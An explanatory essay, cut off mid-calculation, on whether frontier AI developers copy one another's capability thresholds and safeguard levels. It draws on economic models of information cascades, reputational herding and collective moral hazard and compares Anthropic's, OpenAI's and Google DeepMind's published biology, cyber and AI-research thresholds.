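# Herding in how frontier AI developers set capability thresholds and safeguard levels

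## What capability thresholds are and what it would mean to copy them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, several have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that describe how they will look for dangerous capabilities in their models and what they will do if they find them. Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

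Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, half cover automated AI research, and several set the threshold for biological weapons at helping a person with only basic scientific training. Developers may have reached these similar positions by analysing the risk separately, but they may also have looked at what others had published and chosen something close to it. Economists call it herding when people base their judgement on what others have chosen and so give less weight to their own evidence.

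### How a framework works

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is a convenient example because the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the whole chain in one table. The chain starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm and how an AI model would help. In this case, the concern is that terrorists without state backing will become more likely to attack with known biological or chemical agents, and will do so more often.

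OpenAI bases its "High" threshold on this threat. A model crosses the threshold if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Researchers call this added help uplift, and its size depends on the baseline. The same model would look less dangerous if the baseline included recent chatbots.

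Developers rely on proxy tests for capability thresholds because testing directly would mean asking novices to make weapons. Anthropic's tests have included trials of how much a model helps novices, tests of whether it can automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Such tests are often inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models because their testing could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A threshold determination is a developer's decision that a model has crossed a threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out.

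Once a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model, and protections against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers capabilities such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls promises of this kind if-then commitments.

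METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine contain capability thresholds. METR had also counted twelve in March 2025, and its running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that had joined the commitments launched at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not yet published a framework. Existing frameworks change more often than the total. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

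### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity. In principle, a developer could work out the capability threshold from the risk threshold.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how the derivation would go. For each route to harm $j$, the expected harm in a year is

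$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts, $P_j$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h_j$ the harm done by a success. The contribution of AI is this quantity with the model minus the same quantity without it, added up over all routes.

In an invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year to produce and release a known pathogen, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI, and each success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths without AI are therefore 10 a year. If a developer will tolerate at most 20 additional expected deaths a year, it reaches that limit when a model raises the success rate to 3 in 1,000, because expected deaths are then 10 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 30, which is 20 more than without AI. The capability threshold is the level of test performance that corresponds to that success rate.

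OpenAI has only part of a risk threshold. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't attach a probability to that harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the companies' policies, gives OpenAI partial credit for the definition but criticizes the lack of an explicit link between it and the capability thresholds.

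This gap makes copying harder to detect. Two developers who estimated the attempts, success rates and harms separately would disagree about some of them, and outsiders could see where. A threshold without a derivation could have come from anywhere, including a rival's document. But a missing derivation is not necessarily a sign of copying. When Anterola and colleagues applied their own method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. A developer that worked carefully and independently might therefore still end up with a sentence about novices instead of a number.

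### What there is to copy

A developer writing a framework has to decide which dangers to track, where to put each threshold, and how strong the safeguards must be. It could copy any one of these decisions from another developer and make the others itself.

According to METR's table, all of the twelve developers except Cohere include biological weapons in their lists of dangers. OpenAI tracks a danger if the route to severe harm is plausible, tests can measure the relevant capability, and the harm is severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing these criteria. OpenAI thus openly borrowed from Meta's way of choosing dangers, but the resulting lists differ, with AI self-improvement on OpenAI's list and not on Meta's.

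Placing a threshold involves more detailed choices. OpenAI had to decide whom the model would help (a novice or an expert), to make what (a known agent or a new one), by how much, and compared with what baseline. Agreement among developers on all of these would be far more striking than agreement that biological weapons are a concern. The published wordings vary, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that companies set substantially different thresholds, ad hoc and with limited justification. This variation is evidence against wholesale copying, but developers may still have copied the parts that match.

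The strength of safeguards depends on how hard the protections must be to get around, and for whom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a biological threshold close to OpenAI's. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that level be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model. Anthropic's own protections include classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests and answers), special access for vetted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses.

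Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its protections. Two developers with equally capable models but different release practices should therefore need different safeguards. If they adopt the same ones, at least one of them probably did not base its choice on a risk analysis.

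### Herding, and why it would matter

A developer is herding if, given the same evidence, it would have set its threshold elsewhere had its rivals done so. By that test, much imitation is harmless. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, but a company can adopt a rival's reporting format and still judge danger for itself. Even following a rival's judgement can be sensible if the rival has better biologists. In the extreme case, an information cascade, each newcomer rationally ignores its own evidence because so many others have already chosen.

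The cost falls on whoever reads the agreement as confirmation. Twelve similar frameworks may be twelve confirmations or one opinion repeated. If $n$ developers make errors of the same typical size, and any two of those errors have correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With twelve developers and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to between five and six. With a correlation of 0.5 it is fewer than two. The effect reaches beyond the companies, since GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators who built on a consensus may have built on a single early guess.

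If developers herd, later frameworks should resemble earlier ones in details that the evidence does not settle, such as how much training the "novice" has. Revisions should come soon after a rival's publication, with no new finding about the danger in between. Followers should have less risk analysis of their own to show than the developer they followed, and mistakes in early documents should reappear in later ones. Several of these signs could also have other causes.

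### Rival explanations of similarity

Developers build similar models and read the same biology, so careful analysis could lead them to similar thresholds. If that is what happened, thresholds should agree most closely where the evidence is strong and vary more where it is weak. Revisions should follow new trials or incidents, whoever publishes them. Each developer should also be able to show the analysis behind its thresholds, with inputs that differ from its rivals' even where the conclusions match. Only under this explanation would twelve similar frameworks be something like twelve confirmations that the thresholds are right. The evidence on biology is thin, so the close agreement there fits this explanation a little poorly.

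Developers' documents may also be alike because the developers use the same advisers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers Californian and European legal requirements, draws on METR's original proposal, and OpenAI also takes feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Shared advice would produce shared quirks of wording, as herding would, but the quirks should appear first in the adviser's text. Developers that used the adviser should resemble one another more than they resemble those that did not, and the likeness should be there from their first editions instead of growing as they watch each other. An adviser's opinion repeated in twelve documents is no better confirmed than a rival's would be, but the remedy would be more advisers rather than more independence between companies.

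If legal duties make companies' frameworks similar, the similarity should begin or increase around the dates when rules take effect, follow the wording of the law, and be weaker among companies the law doesn't cover. It should also be limited to what the law requires. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. In the passages METR quotes, neither rule specifies how much help to a novice is too much. The law can therefore explain why companies have thresholds much better than it can explain why they set them at similar levels. Some of the laws also grew out of the frameworks, so lawmakers may have taken shared phrases from the companies.

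*Open agreement.* Companies may simply have agreed with one another, as the signatories of the Seoul commitments did when they agreed to publish frameworks. An agreement leaves a dated text and a list of signatories. The signatories should converge on the agreed points and little else, cite the text, and differ from companies that stayed out. In late 2026 companies still seemed to lack such an agreement on the content of safety standards, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, offers a starting point for shared standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as limits agreed among laboratories, with safeguards required before each step up in capability.

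Competitive pressure can keep a developer from adopting strong safeguards even when it is quite sure a danger calls for them, because customers and researchers would go to a rival that did without. Herding differs in that it changes what the developer believes about the risk. Pressure should therefore mostly weaken safeguards, after a rival releases a model or loosens its own rules, without changing the developer's stated view of the danger. This is unusually easy to check in Anthropic's policy, which since version 3.0 (February 2026) has listed what the whole industry ought to do at each threshold beside what Anthropic itself plans to do. Anthropic's reason for separating the two is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For the biological threshold described above, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry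 regardless of what others do. For AI that automates AI research, where the recommended protections are much heavier, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

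## Theories of why organisations copy each other's judgements

Economists and sociologists have offered four main explanations of why organisations copy one another's judgements. An organisation may treat its rivals' decisions as evidence. It may fear that being wrong alone would damage its reputation, or it may imitate because it has no good way of working out the answer itself. It may also expect the authorities to be more lenient if everyone fails at once. All four explanations predict similar decisions, but they differ on when organisations will copy each other and what would stop them.

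### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the idea with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them in turn. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person has also had one tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51% and also go to A. They would have gone there whatever their tip was, so their choice gives the third person no new information. All hundred people eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

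When people in this example join the crowd, their choices don't reveal their own evidence to those who choose after them. This happens even though nobody is foolish or keen to conform. Banerjee shows that a large enough group would do better if the first few people could not see one another's choices.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) starts from similar assumptions. People choose in a fixed order whether to adopt or reject something. Each has private evidence, and their errors are independent. They can see all the earlier choices but none of the evidence behind them. Everyone gains equally from being right. A cascade starts when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. Under mild conditions, a cascade almost certainly starts eventually, and it lasts until something from outside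 disturbs it.

Suppose AI developers decide one after another whether a capability needs stronger safeguards. Before any testing, yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each developer's private tests give the right answer 70% of the time. A developer that is otherwise undecided follows its own tests.

Developer A follows its own test results. If developer B's results support A's decision, B decides the same way. If they don't, the evidence is balanced and B follows its own results. Either way, B's decision reveals its results. Now suppose that A and B have both decided against stronger safeguards, and developer C's tests indicate danger. C can infer two results against stronger safeguards and has one in favour. Its own result cancels one of the other two, and the remaining one makes it 70% likely that deciding against stronger safeguards is right. C therefore makes the same decision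 as A and B. It would have done so whatever its tests showed, so developer D learns nothing from C's decision and is in the same position as C was, as is every developer after D.

The chance that A and B are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels, and C starts afresh as A did. The cascade begins with the first pair that agrees, so the chance that it is a wrong one is

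$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09}=\frac{0.09}{0.58}\approx 0.155$$

or about 15%. If eleven developers made up their minds separately, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. However long the cascade gets, it is roughly as reliable as a majority of five independent judges, who would be wrong 16% of the time. It also forms quickly. The first agreeing pair is complete after three or four decisions on average, and the chance that twelve developers get through without a cascade is about half of one percent. For the individual developer, following is still a good idea, since its own tests would mislead it 30% of the time.

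The 15% figure depends heavily on what undecided developers do. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they toss a coin, and their formula gives about a 25% chance of a wrong cascade for the same tests. If undecided developers always deferred to the one before, B would copy A every time, and the whole industry would have A's 30% chance of being wrong. Developers would also all copy the first one if everyone knew that it had slightly better evidence than the rest. Anthropic published the first framework, so if its rivals thought it even slightly better informed than they were, then in the model they would all follow its judgement.

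Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on a couple of early results no matter how many people join later. In the example, a contradictory public study as reliable as one developer's tests would be enough to make the next developer use its own results again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, in a sequence of 1,000 people whose evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade rises from 81% with no public information to 98% with an average of ten public findings. By contrast, conformity that comes from sanctions, or from the practical benefits of doing what others do, gets stronger as more people join. If developers are in a cascade, modest new evidence should be able to stop them copying each other.

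### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters can see everyone's private evidence, which outsiders can rarely do with real organisations. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used a die to choose one of two urns and asked six people to guess which it was. One urn held two balls of one type and one of another, and the second held the reverse, so a single ball indicated the right urn two times in three. Each person in turn looked privately at a ball from the chosen urn and then announced a guess, earning two dollars if it was correct. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

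Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and then changed what participants were paid for. When pay depended on whether the majority of the group was right, participants relied more on their own draws, and when it depended on agreeing with the majority, they conformed more. Cascades were also less stable than the theory implies. Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, ran sequences of up to 40 people and saw cascades repeatedly collapse and form again. When a cascade switched sides, it went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

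*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled thirteen such experiments. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own evidence, they earned 53% of the money available, hardly more than they would have got by guessing. The average participant abandoned their own evidence only when the odds against it were worse than about 2 to 1, although any odds worse than even should have been enough. Developer C in the example above faces odds of 7 to 3, only slightly worse than 2 to 1.

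Professionals may be better than students at deciding when to follow others. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) ran the urn experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who judged how much information earlier decisions carried better than a student group did. A company with its own biologists probably trusts its tests at least as much as a student trusts one ball from an urn, so pure cascades among developers look less likely from the experiments than from the theory.

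### Fear of being wrong alone

Laboratory participants had no reputation to lose. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, works through their model, in which two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Able managers get real evidence about whether the investment will be profitable, and the others get noise. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers' evidence is correlated. In the simplest version, two able managers always have the same evidence and so make the same mistakes.

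Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Half of all managers are able, an able manager's evidence is right 80% of the time, and the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. Manager A has declined to invest, while manager B's evidence favours investing. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so B still thinks success and failure equally likely. If observers take B's decision as an honest report of B's evidence, then once they learn whether the investment would have paid, they will put these probabilities on B being able:

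| B's decision | B proves right | B proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with A | 65% | 46% |
| Disagrees with A | 53% | 13% |

B copies A because agreeing gives it an average rating of about 56%, compared with 33% for disagreeing. Observers who realise that B is copying learn nothing from its decision and leave its rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%. The large gap is in the right-hand column, because an error B shares with A looks like bad luck. A developer in B's position would match its rivals' threshold even if its own tests suggested a different one, because regulators and customers would forgive a shared mistake more easily.

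Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required able managers' errors to be correlated. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that this is true only in the special case where a manager's evidence gives no hint of the manager's own ability. Suppose instead that the investment looked slightly more likely to succeed than to fail from the start, and that A has invested. B's contrary evidence cancels A's and leaves only the initial view, so if B wants to look right, B invests too, even if everyone's errors are independent. In simple cases like this one, reputational herding and a cascade can produce the same decisions.

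Reputational herding may still be distinguishable from an information cascade. According to *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which tests the theory on stock analysts, people with a high reputation should herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a bad outcome. Herding should also increase when experts' information is highly correlated, which one would not expect from a cascade. The prediction about reputation departs from earlier research, so it is tentative. If it holds for AI companies, less established developers should herd more than established ones.

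### Imitation under uncertainty

In the reputational model, B has useful evidence and suppresses it, but many organisations have little evidence in the first place. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, ask why organisations in a field grow more alike even as they try to change. The two sociologists had noticed the same thing in people. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell would see colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

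DiMaggio and Powell distinguish three pressures that make organisations similar. Coercive pressure, such as laws, and normative pressure, from shared professional training and networks, can affect many organisations at once and make them similar without any copying. Under the third, mimetic pressure, organisations copy each other. They expect more copying when an organisation's goals are ambiguous or when nobody is sure which methods achieve them. The organisation then models itself on others it regards as successful, whether or not it knows why their methods work.

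Frontier safety seems to meet both conditions, since developers do not agree on how much risk is tolerable and have little evidence on which safeguards are enough. The theory also suggests that they would first copy visible features such as committees, named tiers and reporting formats. OpenAI's acknowledgement that its reports parallel Anthropic's would fit this prediction. But DiMaggio and Powell do not specify how much copying a given amount of uncertainty should produce, and almost everything about AI risk is uncertain, so nearly any similarity could count in the theory's favour. The useful test is to compare thresholds across dangers. If developers imitate because they are unsure, their thresholds should be most alike where the evidence is weakest, which is the opposite of what separate analysis would produce.

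### Safety in numbers

*Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) gives a more calculated reason for banks to resemble one another. When one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it. When many fail together, few healthy buyers remain, and a rescue becomes the cheaper option for the regulator. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make the same kinds of loans, so that if they fail, they fail together and are more likely to be rescued.

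Suppose that each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing, and that they are rescued only if both fail. If they lend to unrelated industries, a given bank fails alone with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and both fail together with a probability of 1%. If they make identical loans, they fail together 10% of the time and never alone. Each bank is still just as likely to fail, but its chance of failing without a rescue drops from 9% to zero.

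Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, add that some forms of rescue, such as low interest rates, help everybody at once. Such a policy has drawbacks, so a central bank will use it only if many banks are in trouble. Each bank that takes on more risk therefore makes a rescue more likely, which gives the others a reason to take on more risk too. Economists call this collective moral hazard.

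For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a rescue is leniency from regulators. A regulator can suspend one company's model with fairly little disruption if customers can switch to a rival's, but suspending every leading model because they all share the same weak safeguard would be much more disruptive. Companies know this, which gives each a reason to match its rivals' safeguards without changing its mind about the danger. Competitor clauses can openly create a similar dependence. But this mechanism explains convergence only on weak safeguards, so it is a poor explanation for the stronger biological protections that three developers adopted in 2025.

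### How much agreement is worth

All of these mechanisms make developers' errors correlated. The earlier formula for how many independent judges a group is worth follows from the variance of an average. Suppose that each developer estimates where a threshold belongs, with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ estimates then has variance

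$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of $n$ estimates, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. The average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates, $m = n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With twelve developers and a correlation of 0.6, this is 12/7.6, or about 1.6. Adding more developers would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

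The 0.6 is only an illustration. Estimating the real figure would require knowing how wrong each developer is, which is very hard for capabilities that have not yet caused a disaster.

### Why similarity does not reveal copying

Early research on financial markets struggled to distinguish copying from similar decisions made independently. Many investors may buy the same "hot" stocks simply because they have received the same information (Devenow and Welch, 1996). *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2015) describes how empirical researchers nevertheless looked for clusters of similar trades and called them herding.

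Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, explains why better statistics on the same data may not show whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Each member's behaviour is part of that average. Manski compares the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements or reflected them.

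A simplified version of his model shows the difficulty. Let $y_i$ be the strictness of developer $i$'s threshold, $\bar{y}$ the average strictness across developers, and $x$ the evidence of danger that they all share:

$$y_i = \beta\bar{y} + \delta x + u_i$$

Here $\beta$ measures copying, $\delta$ measures the direct response to evidence, and $u_i$ covers whatever is peculiar to one company. If these peculiarities average out to zero, then averaging both sides and solving for $\bar{y}$ gives

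$$\bar{y} = \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}\,x$$

Developers that copy a good deal ($\beta = 0.5$) and respond moderately to evidence ($\delta = 1$) will have an average threshold of $2x$, and so will developers that never copy ($\beta = 0$) but respond twice as strongly to evidence ($\delta = 2$). An outsider who sees only the thresholds and the shared evidence cannot tell the two cases apart.

Influence would be easier to detect after an event that affected one developer without changing the others' evidence. For example, a company might tighten its biological threshold because a new chief executive is personally more cautious. If rivals then tightened theirs with no new finding about biology, that would suggest influence. Records of private evidence would be better still, since they could show that a developer decided against what its own tests indicated. Anderson and Holt had such records for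 every participant. For AI companies, the equivalent would be internal test results and early drafts, preferably drafts from before a rival published. Dates alone are weaker evidence, because a company that moves second may have been doing the same analysis more slowly. Studies of banks and credit rating agencies cover far more decisions, which makes some of these comparisons possible.

### How well the theories fit AI developers

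In a standard cascade, people see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Developers also publish reasons, which should weaken cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone can see the evidence behind earlier choices. In that version, people's evidence becomes public even when they act against it, and a long enough run of contrary results changes what everyone does. How far this protects developers depends on how much evidence they publish. Rivals can assess the evidence in a test report, but they learn little beyond the decision itself from a threshold published without a derivation.

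Whether cascades form also depends on how finely people can vary their choices. Banerjee describes a variant in which people choose a point on a continuous scale, and their choices converge on the truth because others can infer from each choice exactly what evidence lay behind it. Developers can adjust a threshold's wording in small steps, for instance by changing how much training the "novice" has, but the decision to activate safeguards is closer to yes or no. Cascades are therefore more plausible in activation decisions than in the wording of thresholds.

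Developers can also revise their thresholds and safeguards, whereas people in the basic models choose only once. Developers can use new evidence when they revise, so an early mistake should not last as long as the cascade model implies. Revision weakens reputational herding and imitation under uncertainty much less, since each revision is another chance to move closer to other developers.

These theories can apply even when there are few developers. A cascade needs only two agreeing decisions to start, and Scharfstein and Stein's model has only two managers. But a leading developer among a dozen knows that others are watching and might choose a strict threshold partly in the hope that they will follow, a motive that people in the cascade models don't have. A developer may also want to stand out as the most careful. Banerjee finds that extra rewards for being first to the right answer reduce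 herding, though much of it remains unless those rewards are large.

The worked example treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which may be its least realistic feature. Suppose a developer activates safeguards whenever it puts the chance of danger above 25%. If its initial estimate is 50% and its test is right 70% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the estimate only to 30%. The developer therefore activates safeguards whatever the test shows, as does every other developer with the same rule. They act alike without copying each other, and a rival that knows the rule learns nothing about the danger from their decisions. This may partly explain the biological safeguards of 2025, which all three companies activated because they could not rule out the danger.

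## The published thresholds compared side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for several of the same dangers, so their wording is the easiest to check for signs of copying.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI still applies version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. When OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document on legal requirements in May, it described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, which the company lists with the date 17 April. It is easy to miss because it is the only edition the company published without a press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's comparison of twelve policies predates version 3.1 and uses version 3.0,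 along with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Biology, higher | The model replaces scarce world-class specialists | The model helps an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or completes production without people | None |
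| Cyberattacks | None | High: attacks become much easier to scale. Critical: the model attacks many well-protected systems unaided | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| AI research | The model replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | High: the equivalent of a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or progress in one-fifth of the time | Progress speeds up substantially, or the model can replace any research team |
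| Manipulation | None | None | Exploratory threshold |

### Biological and chemical weapons

All three companies worry that a model will enable people to make biological or chemical weapons they could not otherwise make. Anthropic describes these people as having a basic technical background, for example an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's "novice" also has a basic technical background, but it must be relevant. Google DeepMind instead describes them as having low to medium resources. A trained virologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but not OpenAI's.

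The companies also differ on what the attacker has to achieve. OpenAI asks whether the model enables a novice to create a known threat. Anthropic asks whether it helps someone both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a student grow a pathogen, but was useless for spreading it, could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Google DeepMind assesses additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. It also has a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Its thresholds include radiological and nuclear weapons, which the other two companies leave out.

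The baselines for measuring uplift differ too. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives an example baseline, the best AI models of 2023, for its higher biological threshold but states none for the lower one. Amazon's 2025 framework compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, without fixing a date.

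The baseline's date matters because a moving baseline can hide a large total change. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and each new generation of models raises that chance by 50%. No model crosses the threshold if the developer compares each generation with the last, but the second generation crosses it if the developer uses a fixed starting point, since 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

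Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all avoid this problem, but with different baselines. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are close in practice, because few people used chatbots before late 2022. Anthropic's is more demanding, because the models of 2023 could already explain a fair amount of biology and a newer model has to add to that to reach the threshold. There is little scientific reason to prefer one year to another, so a company copying a rival's threshold could easily have copied the baseline too. The mismatch suggests each company worked out at least this part for itself.

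The higher thresholds have less in common. Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit to build a weapon capable of causing an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can produce a regulated or new agent without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's threshold thus depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist, while OpenAI's depends mainly on whether the resulting agent is new. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold of this kind.

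The recommended safeguards against theft show a similar pattern. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which ranks the security of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) from 1 to 5 according to the attackers it should stop. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for its biological threshold, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for the lower threshold, without giving a RAND level. For the higher threshold, it suggests something close to level 4, depending on who the likely attackers are. The shared scale makes the two policies look alike, but it doesn't specify how much security a given danger needs.

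### Cyberattacks

The three companies disagree most clearly about cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so no level of hacking ability triggers stronger safeguards under it. Its four thresholds concern known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic describes the framework as only one part of its approach to safety, so it may still restrict dangerous cyber uses under other policies.

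OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both thresholds depend heavily on how much the model can do alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, objects that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. It also calls High vague and Critical extremely high. Astra nevertheless reached Critical in September 2026, less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the definition. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

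A model reaches Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Automation is not required, so a model that made a criminal gang ten times as productive could reach the threshold even if people still directed every step. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security as for biology. It accepts that state-backed attackers might want to steal such a model, but does not recommend a higher level because automated defence and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage, and stricter security would slow innovation. This is a judgement about how well society can adapt, and another company could reasonably disagree.

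Meta's 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's here. Its scenarios include the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected company network, and the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software. Both companies distinguish between breaking into a defended network and finding new flaws. They may have influenced each other, especially as OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing dangers. But penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, make the same distinction, so both could have taken it from ordinary security practice. Meta also includes large-scale fraud and scams, for which OpenAI has no threshold.

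### Automated AI research

Companies worry about automated AI research because it could make every other danger arrive before they can prepare safeguards. Their thresholds combine two kinds of test, whether AI could replace the researchers and whether progress has sped up.

The replacement tests are fairly similar. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. OpenAI's threshold is a "superhuman" research scientist, and Amazon's is full automation of frontier model development. The cost condition that Anthropic and Google DeepMind share could be borrowed, but anyone who thought about replacement for long would probably add it, because a system that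 costs a thousand times as much as the staff does not really replace them.

Anthropic and OpenAI set very different tests for speed. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. To illustrate, it supposes that compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which makes models' effective scale grow ninefold. A doubled rate then means growth of

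$$9^2 = 81$$

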